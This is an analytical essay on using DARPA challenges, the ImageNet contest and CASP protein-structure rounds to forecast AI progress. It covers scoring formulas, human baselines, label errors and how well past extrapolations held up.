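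The Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009. The U.S. Army's April 2013 budget request, *FCS Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2013), lists $34.8 million for the programme's unmanned ground vehicles in fiscal year 2012 and nothing for 2013 to 2016. Read strictly, the goal of making a third of the fleet unmanned had become meaningless by 2015, because that fleet did not exist.

On any ordinary reading, the armed forces missed the goal by a wide margin. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's head of acquisition, said before the deadline that the Army would fall well short, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult.

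The Army sent an estimated 7,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan for scouting, bomb disposal and clearing routes, Federal News Network reports. But it had bought wartime systems outside its regular programmes, which left them without money for upkeep, according to the U.S. Army's *Dyess: 'Culture shift' needed for greater acceptance of unmanned systems*. It was getting rid of those it considered ineffective.

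Stanley's win was little reason to be more confident that the 2015 goal would be met, because the goal did not require vehicles to drive themselves. The Army's budget requests were a better guide.

### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA next applied the same approach to disaster response. In the Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, robots had to do the work of people at a damaged industrial site. In the final, they had 60 minutes to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, climbing stairs, turning a valve and using a power tool. Human operators guided the robots over a deliberately unreliable communications link, so completing the course did not show that a robot could work without human help.

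Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks in time. (Defense Media Network reports eight finishers, apparently confusing the number of teams with the number of tasks.) KAIST, a South Korean team, finished in under 45 minutes and won the $2 million first prize, but the press paid more attention to the robots that fell over.

As in the desert races, the pass mark hid large differences in ability. A robot that did seven tasks and fell on the last was far more capable than one that fell getting out of the car, but neither finished. Unlike DARPA's races, this contest at least awarded points for each task. DARPA says it made the final harder after teams did well in the December 2013 trials, so comparing scores between rounds is still risky.

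DARPA has not held the contest again, so today's humanoid robots have not been scored on its course. Recent robots can get up after a fall or run a half-marathon, but neither feat involves valves, stairs or power tools.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

In its Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA asked for systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. At the qualifying event in June 2015, 28 teams' systems had 24 hours to examine 131 programs with deliberate flaws. Together, the systems found flaws in at least 99 of the programs, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

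Only the top seven teams could advance. In *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the security company Trail of Bits describes how its system found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94 to remove them, but came ninth because of one serious fault. Anyone who judged the field by its finalists would have overlooked a system that could handle most of the test.

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 and lasted just over nine hours, according to the timings in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* (Kerner, 2016) reports that the seven systems produced 421 replacement programs over 96 rounds, and that DARPA spent about $55 million on the contest over three years. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

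The final scores say little about how capable the systems were. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain that each system earned points for each program in each round as follows:

**score = availability × security × proven flaws**

Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if a repair slowed the program or broke some of its functions. Security was 2 if no opponent proved a flaw in the system's version of the program, and 1 otherwise. The last factor rose from 1 to 2 as the system proved flaws in more opponents' versions. Multiplying the three gave a maximum score of 4, but a system that did nothing still scored 2 if no opponent proved a flaw in its version, and 1 if one did. A score of 2 could therefore reflect skilful repairs or weak opponents.

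Mayhem then entered a contest against 14 of the world's best human teams, which provided a human baseline that RoboCup lacks. It came last with 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, notes that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Brumley runs ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem, but the published scores support the claim that Mayhem was competitive with the weaker teams.

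Mike Walker, the programme's manager, said in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that the contest had given "clear proof of principle". However, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*, he compared the systems to Stanley, which had made history but could not handle traffic. He said the systems worked only on a very simple research operating system and would need a huge amount of engineering before they could guard real networks.

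### The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025

Seven years later, DARPA launched a second contest with real open-source software and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. Afterward, DARPA (2024) admitted that it had not known whether its hypothesis would be proven.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 |
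|---|---|---|
| Software | Purpose-built programs on a research operating system | Real open-source projects, mostly with planted flaws |
| Format | Systems attack and defend against each other | Systems find and repair flaws for developers |
| Language models | None | Up to $50,000 of use per team in the final |
| Running time | About 9 hours | About 143 hours |
| Published result | 421 replacement programs | 54 of 63 planted flaws found, 43 repaired |

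DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws planted in the final and repaired 43. They found 86% of the planted flaws, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA describes its 68% repair rate, up from 25%, as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 repairs are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for such flaws.

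All these figures combine the work of seven systems, so they overstate what any one of them could do. The rise from 37% to 86% also does not measure technical progress alone. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), after the semifinal the organisers relaxed the limits on computing infrastructure, held three unscored practice rounds, and stopped requiring teams to find a flaw themselves before they could get credit for repairing it.

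DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task means any successful submission, whether proof of a flaw, a repair, an assessment of a report, or a bundle linking these. One flaw could count as several tasks, because several teams could succeed on it and each could do so in several ways. The teams spent $359,000 during the final, including $82,000 on language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they repaired (43 planted and 11 real). Neither average includes the cost of building the systems.

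Brumley reports that researchers had earlier run Mayhem on 37,391 real programs and found 13,875 new bugs for 28 cents each, far less than the $152. The 28 cents covered only finding a bug, not repairing it while keeping the program working. A forecaster who plotted the two costs on one curve would wrongly conclude that automated security had become hundreds of times more expensive.

Reliability decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the competition. Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Some of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta.

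To judge how hard the test was, the researchers tried basic tools on the same flaws under ideal laboratory conditions. A standard automated testing tool found 34 of the 63 flaws, and two simple AI agents correctly repaired 31 and 33. The researchers conclude that a system that applied these techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three. The finalists also found 22 flaws that the standard tool missed, which the researchers attribute mainly to language models. The contest therefore showed a real advance, but also how much capability a team could lose through ordinary breakdowns.

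Correct repairs are also hard to count. When two reviewers checked the simple agents' repairs by hand, they rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's, all of which had passed the automatic tests. Some repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Among the five highest-ranked finalists, the share of correct repairs ranged from 23% to 100%. A forecast about automated repair would need to specify who checks the repairs and how.

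The models in these systems are now more than a year old, and evaluators test the cyber abilities of newer ones directly.

### How to use a pass-or-fail result

A prize gives an achievement a clear date. Stanley crossed the line on 8 October 2005, and nobody has to argue about whether the vehicle of 2004 had "nearly" done it. But the date also depends on the threshold the organisers chose. With exactly the same vehicles, the prize would have gone unclaimed again in 2005 if the time limit had been six and a half hours instead of ten, and Sandstorm would have finished in 2004 if the course had been seven miles long.

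To predict a success, a forecaster needs measurements that a pass-or-fail result leaves out, such as miles per failure, tasks completed, or the share of flaws found. These help only if they are taken several times under similar conditions. DARPA held two desert races and then changed the task, so even the best measure of progress in desert driving has only two data points.

Forecasting a technology's use requires still other evidence. In 2007, a forecaster interested in driverless taxis would have done better to ask how many miles a company's cars could drive between serious errors, what each vehicle cost and who would permit it on the road, none of which was in the race results.

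## ImageNet: a fixed test scored every year

DARPA ran only two desert races, but ImageNet produced eight yearly results on almost the same task. It had no target score or deadline, so the remaining questions are whether the earlier results could have been used to predict the 2012 breakthrough and what the falling error rate meant.

### The photographs and the score

The organisers took 1,000 categories from the full ImageNet collection, which held over 14 million labelled photographs by 2014. They gathered pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the right object (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Entrants got about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train their programs and another 50,000, the *validation set*, to check those programs. The organisers withheld the labels of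 another 100,000 test photographs (150,000 in 2010).

Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a lamp. The rules in ImageNet (2012) therefore allow five guesses, so that a program loses nothing by naming other objects in the picture:

**top-5 error = test photographs whose official label is not among the five guesses ÷ all test photographs**

Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5%, and one team scored exactly that in 2014. Many later studies instead report top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the first guess is right. Those figures are not comparable with the contest's error rates.

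### The winning errors

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Share of errors removed since the previous year | Entries, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | 35 |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft) | 3.57% | 46% | 157 |
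| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% | 172 |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | 25% | 115 |

The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones come from the official ImageNet results. The entry counts come from the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

The organisers changed 321 of the test's 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced 90 with dog breeds in 2012, after which the list stayed the same. The results from 2010, 2011 and 2012, the year of the breakthrough, therefore come from three different lists of categories.

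The error rate fell most in percentage points in 2012, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors. Progress after AlexNet was fairly predictable. Between 2012 and 2014 the error rate fell by about 36% a year. Extending that rate gives 4.2% for 2015, 2.7% for 2016 and 1.7% for 2017, all within 0.7 points of the actual results. A straight line through the same years drops below zero in 2016.

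The contest ended in July 2017 with a workshop, ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), and the organisers handed the challenges over to Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Researchers have continued to test their models on the validation set, whose labels are public.

### AlexNet and its three error rates

The winners in 2010 and 2011 had described each photograph using features designed by people, such as patterns of edges, and then trained a comparatively simple classifier on those descriptions. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a *convolutional neural network*. Such a network passes small filters across the image in successive layers and learns from the training photographs what each filter should respond to. Their network, which became known as AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable numbers, and they trained it on graphics chips.

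Sources give different figures for its error because the team submitted more than one version. The version trained only on the contest's own photographs had an error of 16.4%, and one also trained on other ImageNet pictures had an error of 15.3%. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also report 17.0% on the 2010 test photographs in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The right figure for the progress curve is 16.4%, because the other winning errors in the table are also for entries that used only the contest's training data.

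### The size of the jump

Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error fell by 2.4 points. AlexNet then cut it by 9.4 points in one year:

**jump = 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years**

Error rates seldom fall in a straight line, because it is easier to go from 50% to 49% than from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with the inverse of the error rate. The inverse, which is the average number of photographs per mistake, rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10. On that scale the jump is 2.22 ÷ 0.33 − 1, or nearly six years. All three results fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

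The next table shows what would happen if the 2011 error had been one point lower or higher.

| Scale | Jump with the actual 25.8% in 2011 | With 24.8% | With 26.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.9 years | 1.5 years | 6.4 years |
| Logarithm of the error | 4.1 years | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 5.7 years | 3.2 years | 11.8 years |

A difference of one point therefore changes the answer from a year and a half to almost twelve years, which crosses AI Impacts' threshold. The change of categories could easily have caused a one-point difference. The Xerox team scored 25.8% in 2011 and 27.1% in 2012, when the contest added the dog breeds, although the team's membership and methods had also changed.

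The estimate also depends on which team's progress sets the expected rate. The Xerox team had come second in 2010 with an error of 33.6%, which it cut by 7.8 points in a year. At that rate, AlexNet's result came only about ten weeks early. The winners' curve is the fairer standard because catching up with a leader is easier than improving on one, but two years of results are too few to establish any rate. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

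### Could anyone have foreseen 2012?

Forecasting another 2.4-point drop in the winning error rate would have given 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet did far better than that, but no other entry reached it. The runner-up scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

The contest's results before 2012 gave no sign of how well neural networks would do, because nobody had entered one. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) counts no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and one in 2012. It quotes Hinton and two other pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who recalled that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before 2012.

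Better evidence came from outside the contest. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland won a competition for recognising German traffic signs with convolutional networks trained on graphics chips. Their system made fewer mistakes than the people who took the same test. But it had to distinguish only 43 kinds of sign, all designed to be easy to tell apart, so researchers working with more varied photographs could reasonably doubt that the method would work as well for them.

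Small image collections also gave little hint of how large the advantage of convolutional networks would be. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) retested older programs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. An early convolutional network got 88.5% right, and the best earlier kind of method got 85.6%. PASCAL VOC, the yearly photograph contest that ImageNet's organisers used as a model, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the breakthrough to the combination of far more training data, efficient programs and graphics chips. The chips alone were not enough, since the University of Amsterdam's team had already used one in 2011 to train a classifier of the older kind.

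An attentive observer in 2011 could therefore have identified neural networks as a possible source of surprise, and should have allowed for an error rate much lower than the curve implied. But the results on traffic signs and tiny images were not enough to calculate how much lower it would be, or in which year the drop would come.

### The 5.1% human baseline

In 2014 the organisers measured how well people do on the same test. The often-quoted human error of 5.1% is that of one person, Andrej Karpathy, an author of the organisers' paper. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. GoogLeNet, that year's winning program, had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500. A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs and then labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%. GoogLeNet's error on those 258 was 5.8%.

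Both annotators worked from a list of the 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures for each. They averaged about a minute per photograph, so Karpathy's practice took roughly a working day. The paper calls them experts, meaning that they had learned the categories. They were not experts on dogs, and 37% of Karpathy's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or species. Another 24% arose because he did not realise that the right category was on the list.

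The year in which programs overtook people depends on which human result one chooses.

| Human standard | Error | First winner below it |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Karpathy | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Karpathy's optimistic estimate, without careless mistakes | About 3% | 2016 |
| At least one of the two annotators right, on 204 shared photographs | 2.4% | 2017 |

The last standard is generous to the humans, since together they get up to ten guesses. Even the 5.1% is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way, because it is based on fewer than 80 mistakes. In early 2015, Google researchers reported a 4.8% error and described their system as better than human raters, but that lead was well within the margin of error. Microsoft's 3.57% later that year was outside that margin.

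By then, programs could sort photographs into these 1,000 categories more accurately than a person with a day's practice. They had been trained on about 1,200 examples of each category, which helps in telling dog breeds apart. This accuracy did not mean they saw as well as people in general. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed none of Karpathy's mistakes to either cause. They also predicted that people would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to beat the programs. Within about 15 months, a winning program was more accurate than even their trained annotator.

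### New photographs

Recht and colleagues tested whether programs would do as well on photographs that no researcher had used. They collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and online workers who followed the same instructions. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best program's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 2013 contest winner's 89%, so the researchers equated the loss with about five years of progress.

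Their obvious suspicion was that years of tuning on one set of photographs had produced programs that worked only on that set. In that case the newest programs should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The researchers summarise the relationship in percentages:

**accuracy on new photographs = 1.11 × accuracy on old photographs − 20.2**

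A program that improves from 75% to 80% on the old photographs should therefore improve from about 63% to 68.6% on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, programs scored almost the same as they had on the old ones.

Forecasters can mostly trust the curve, because improvements on the old test were real, but thresholds are less reliable. If a slightly different choice of photographs can raise the best program's top-5 error from 4% to 10%, the year in which a program passes 5.1% is not very informative by itself. A fair comparison with people would require them to label the new photographs too, since they might also find them harder.

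### New labels

Recht and colleagues copied the original labelling method, so their test could not show whether programs had learned that method's quirks. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) kept the old photographs and changed the labels. The original workers had confirmed or rejected one proposed label at a time. Beyer and colleagues showed five people up to eight candidate labels together and let them accept several.

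For the less accurate half of the programs tested, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones. For the more accurate half, which were mostly newer, it came with only 0.51. Part of the recent progress had come from predicting which of several correct labels was the official one. For example, photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two leading programs matched it 71% of the time.

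The share of official labels that are wrong depends heavily on what counts as an error. The organisers checked 1,500 test photographs and found five mistakes, or 0.3%. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts found problems with 41% of the validation labels that software had flagged as suspicious and 16% of those it had not flagged. These counts include photographs for which a second label was equally valid. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an overall estimate of about 20% from that work.

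The most thorough count is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and marked where each object was. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category. Earlier relabelling projects found only 11% to 22%, partly because their annotators did not look as hard for extra objects.

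### Image recognition in 2026

Volkov and colleagues also scored recent models on the old and new labels, leaving out the photographs with no valid category.

| Model | Type | Top-1 accuracy, old labels | Top-1 accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's categories | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained to match pictures with text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose chatbot model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
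| Qwen3-VL | General-purpose chatbot model | 71.0% | 77.0% |

EVA-02's score on the old labels is too high to come from correct answers alone. It matches the old labels on about 43,940 of the 48,114 photographs, but it gives a valid answer on only about 42,570 of the photographs whose old label was correct. At least 1,370 or so of the matches must therefore come from the 4,150 photographs whose old label was wrong. This means EVA-02 repeats the official mistake on at least about a third of them, presumably because the labels on its training photographs contain the same mistakes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score on the old labels can mean that a model reproduces more of their errors.

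The general-purpose models look much weaker, but the comparison is not entirely fair because they weren't trained on this answer key. On photographs with one valid category and a wrong old label, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that such models' scores also depend on test details such as how many pictures they receive at once and in what order. Newer general-purpose models have come out since these tests.

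Models now also help to produce the labels used for scoring. Kisel and colleagues showed their annotators difficult photographs on which a model had disagreed with them, and about half the time the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone now labels these photographs better than untrained online workers like those who checked the original labels, and that trained people working with a model do better still.

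## CASP: a blind test with new problems every two years

Researchers tested programs on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and some of the later progress came from learning the quirks of the labels. CASP sets new problems in every round, so a high score is more convincing, but results are harder to compare from one round to the next.

### From a chain of amino acids to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, of 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but measuring the shape takes far more work. They may have to grow crystals of the protein and record how the crystals scatter X-rays, or freeze the protein and photograph it with an electron microscope. The protein structure problem is to calculate the shape from the order of the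 amino acids.

Before each round, CASP's organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they are about to measure, or have measured but not released. Entrants receive each protein's amino acid sequence and usually have three weeks to return a model, or 72 hours if an automatic server produces it. Assessors then compare the models with the measured shape. They do not know who made which model, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues explain in their overview of the 2018 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2019). The rules also bar assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge (CASP, 2020).

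The hardest targets are proteins that do not resemble any known structure. For the others, entrants can start from a *template*, the measured shape of a related protein, and adapt it.

Because the targets change, a better average may only mean that the proteins were easier. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* describes how the scoring can also hide real progress. Assessors split large proteins into parts and score each part separately, but they may keep two parts together if an entrant has correctly predicted how they fit. The scored units may therefore become larger and harder as entrants improve. CASP's organisers correct for some of this by plotting scores against a measure of difficulty that depends on how closely each target resembles known structures. By that measure, the hardest targets of 2014, 2016 and 2018 were about equally difficult.

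### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main score compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with its measured position. Software first lays the model over the measured structure as closely as it can. It then counts how many of the atoms are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

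**GDT_TS = (% within 1 Å + % within 2 Å + % within 4 Å + % within 8 Å) ÷ 4**

Suppose a model of a 100-amino-acid protein places 30 of them within 1 ångström, 55 within 2, 80 within 4 and 95 within 8. Its score is (30 + 55 + 80 + 95) ÷ 4, or 65.

A random model typically scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the chain's overall shape is usually right, and above about 75, many of the finer details are too. A model that scores above 90 is roughly as accurate as a measurement. Even a model with every amino acid within 2 ångströms of its measured position needs 60% of them within 1 ångström to reach 90. A perfect 100 is very unlikely, since the measured structures contain errors.

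Very different models can get the same score. A model that misplaces every amino acid by 3 ångströms scores 50, and so does one that places half of them exactly right and the other half far from their correct positions.

### Ten flat years, then a rise

Predictions improved rapidly in the first rounds, from 1994, but from a very low start. According to CASP, the first reasonably accurate model of a protein built without a template probably came in 2000. For years afterwards, most such successes involved small proteins of up to 120 amino acids. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who entered his own program that year, describes accuracy on the hardest targets as basically flat for roughly ten years before 2012.

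Progress was also slow for a decade on proteins with templates. CASP reports that models of these proteins improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years.

The next table shows the scores for the hardest targets alongside the precision of predicted contacts, a secondary measure that began to rise in 2014.

| Round | Precision of the best contact predictions | Average GDT_TS of the best models, hardest targets |
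|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 20% or slightly more | Flat for about ten years |
| 2014 | 27% | Slight rise |
| 2016 | 47% | 52.9 |
| 2018 | 70% | 65.7 |
| 2020 | No noticeable change | About 85 |

The last score is the endpoint of the organisers' trend line for the hardest proteins, so it is only roughly comparable with the two averages above it.

### Predicted contacts as an early sign

Two amino acids can be far apart along the chain and still touch once it has folded. CASP counts them as in *contact* if particular carbon atoms in them are less than 8 ångströms apart. Enough correct contacts determine the shape, much as a list of which towns are close together helps to reconstruct a map.

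Researchers infer contacts between amino acids from a protein's evolution. If a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at one position, a mutation at a touching position may make room for it. Across hundreds of related proteins, the two positions then tend to change together.

For a long time this worked poorly, partly because correlations can be indirect. If position A touches B, and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. Newer statistical methods considered all pairs of positions at once and could separate direct from indirect links. Twenty-six methods in 2016 beat the best method of 2014. By 2018, groups were using deep neural networks that treated the grid of possible contacts as an image, with techniques similar to those that had succeeded on ImageNet.

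CASP's precision figures cover only a small share of each group's predictions. For a chain of 150 amino acids, the assessors would take the 30 contacts a group was most sure of, counting only those between positions at least 24 places apart. Six of these would be correct at 20% precision, about 14 at 47%, and 21 at 70%.

After the 2016 round, a forecaster could have extended the latest rise of 20 points and predicted a precision of 67% for 2018, close to the actual 70%. Converting that precision into a GDT_TS score would have been harder. Earlier rounds had shown a link between contacts and accurate structures, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues found it much stronger in 2018. The forecaster could still have predicted a marked improvement on the hardest proteins two years ahead from CASP's published figures. Some groups had also begun testing neural networks for contacts in 2016, which would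 have supported the prediction.

The same approach would have failed in the following round. Another rise of 23 points would have taken contact precision to 93% in 2020, but precision hardly changed, while the score for the hardest proteins rose by about 19 points. A forecaster who relied on contact precision would have seen a stall in the round that brought the largest advance in CASP's history.

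This happened partly because the measure no longer reflected what the best methods could do. An accurate structure also shows which amino acids touch, so AlphaFold2, the program behind the 2020 advance, must have predicted contacts with far more than 70% precision, but the contact category evidently did not capture this. There was also less room for improvement, since the best predictions for ten of the 31 hardest targets in 2018 had already reached 100% precision. CASP dropped the category before its 2022 round.

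### AlphaFold and the forecast of 2018

DeepMind, which had built AlphaGo, entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Its program AlphaFold predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids, while most groups predicted only whether the pair touched. AlphaFold assigned probabilities to a range of distances for each pair, then adjusted the whole chain until its distances fitted those probabilities as well as possible.

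AlQuraishi compared the advance with the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. The runner-up, the Zhang group, improved by almost exactly that average. AlphaFold improved by about 1.8 times the average, which amounts to 1.6 years' more progress than expected.

The double step had a plausible explanation. Jinbo Xu's group had also predicted distances but used a simple method to fold the chain, while the Zhang group had a sophisticated folding method but predicted only contacts. Combining Xu's distance predictions with the Zhang group's folding method might have produced a larger gain. AlQuraishi thought that, without AlphaFold, the field might not have seen the combined effect until 2020.

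AlQuraishi then extrapolated the trend, including AlphaFold. If it continued, the mean score on the hardest proteins might reach about 85 in two more rounds, by 2022. AlQuraishi thought that predicting a protein's overall shape could be called a solved problem at that level.

The forecast came with strong reservations. AlQuraishi saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. Laboratories were not measuring new structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data would not help. DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, and its engineering might not bring the same gain again. The trend was based on only a few rounds, whose targets varied in difficulty. The best models were also much further from a solution on a stricter version of the score.

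A journal version of the same analysis, AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, changed the horizon to about five years, which would mean 2024.

### AlphaFold2 in 2020

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that the best models scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 units assessed in the 2020 round. Nearly all of the best models came from DeepMind's new program, AlphaFold2, and other groups beat it on only four units. On the hardest targets, about 30% of the best models scored above 90 and 75% scored at least 80.

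AlphaFold2 works from the aligned sequences of related proteins, whereas AlphaFold used a statistical summary of how positions in those sequences change together. It repeatedly revises its estimate of which amino acids are close together, then outputs the finished three-dimensional structure. DeepMind trained the whole system on the accuracy of that structure. Earlier systems were trained to predict distances, and a separate program then used those distances to fold the protein.

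AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, rejected the suggestion that the 2018 post had predicted this, and disclosed two further expectations from that time.

| What AlQuraishi expected in 2018 | Expected date | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of about 85 on the hardest proteins | 2022 | Trend line at about 85 |
| Median error of 4 Å | 2022 | 1.6 Å |
| Scores above 90 for most targets | Late 2020s | About two-thirds of targets above 90 |

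The 2018 post contains only the first of these expectations. The rest is recollection, which is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but AlQuraishi had little reason to exaggerate a mistake. The size of the surprise also depends on the milestone, since the overall shape came two years early and the fine detail about eight.

AlQuraishi noted that the second-best group of 2020 was about where one would expect if the error were to fall to 4 ångströms by 2022. The forecast was therefore reasonable for the rest of the field but badly wrong about AlphaFold2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) report that the automatic servers of 2020, which did not include AlphaFold2, performed about as well as the best entries of any kind in 2018. Other groups had therefore matched the first AlphaFold within one round.

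By AI Impacts' formula, the jump on the hardest proteins looks surprisingly small. The average had risen by 12.8 points from 2016 to 2018, or 6.4 a year, and it then rose by about 19.3:

**jump = 19.3 ÷ 6.4 − 2 = 1.0 year**

One can instead measure what share of the remaining distance to 100 each round removed, as with ImageNet's error rates. That share was 27% in 2018 and about 56% in 2020, which gives a jump of 3.2 years. Both methods give a jump far below the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial, because they treat the fast progress of 2016 to 2018 as normal. Also including the flat decade would give a slower trend and a much larger jump.

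A straight line through the 2016 and 2018 scores gives 78.5 for 2020 and 91.3 for 2022. It would have been more accurate than AlQuraishi's more careful forecast, although nobody could have had much confidence in a line based on two points. In 2012, the same method would have predicted no progress.

### Errors in the answer key

Until 2020, assessors could usually assume that a difference between a predicted structure and the measured one was an error in the prediction. AlphaFold2 made that assumption unsafe. One of the lowest-scoring targets was a protein measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which infers distances between atoms from their behaviour in a magnetic field. The best predictions fit the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's published structure did.

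Crystals cause a different kind of error, because neighbouring molecules can push parts of a protein out of shape. An assessor examined 105 amino acids in seven targets where good models disagreed with the measurement, and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule. In those regions, the model was probably closer than the measurement to the protein's shape in a living cell.

The hardest proteins to predict also tended to have the least precisely measured structures, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) could not tell whether AlphaFold2's slightly lower scores on them came from worse predictions or from less accurate experimental structures. CASP had approached saturation in a single round, without the gradual flattening of scores that would usually give forecasters warning.

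### An assumption about physics

In 2008, CASP added a category called refinement, in which groups received a fairly good model and tried to improve it. Most groups simulated the forces between atoms. The organisers had assumed that methods based on patterns in data would reach a limit, and that atomic accuracy would require physics. In their 2021 overview, they concede that the results "suggest that assumption was incorrect". No refined model came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold2 achieved directly, and only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average.

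AlQuraishi had partly shared the assumption, recalling in 2020 that an error of 1.6 ångströms might have seemed unachievable without physical simulation. The RoboCup committee had similarly doubted that its robots would ever run. Both judgements were reasonable given the methods that existed, but new methods overturned them.

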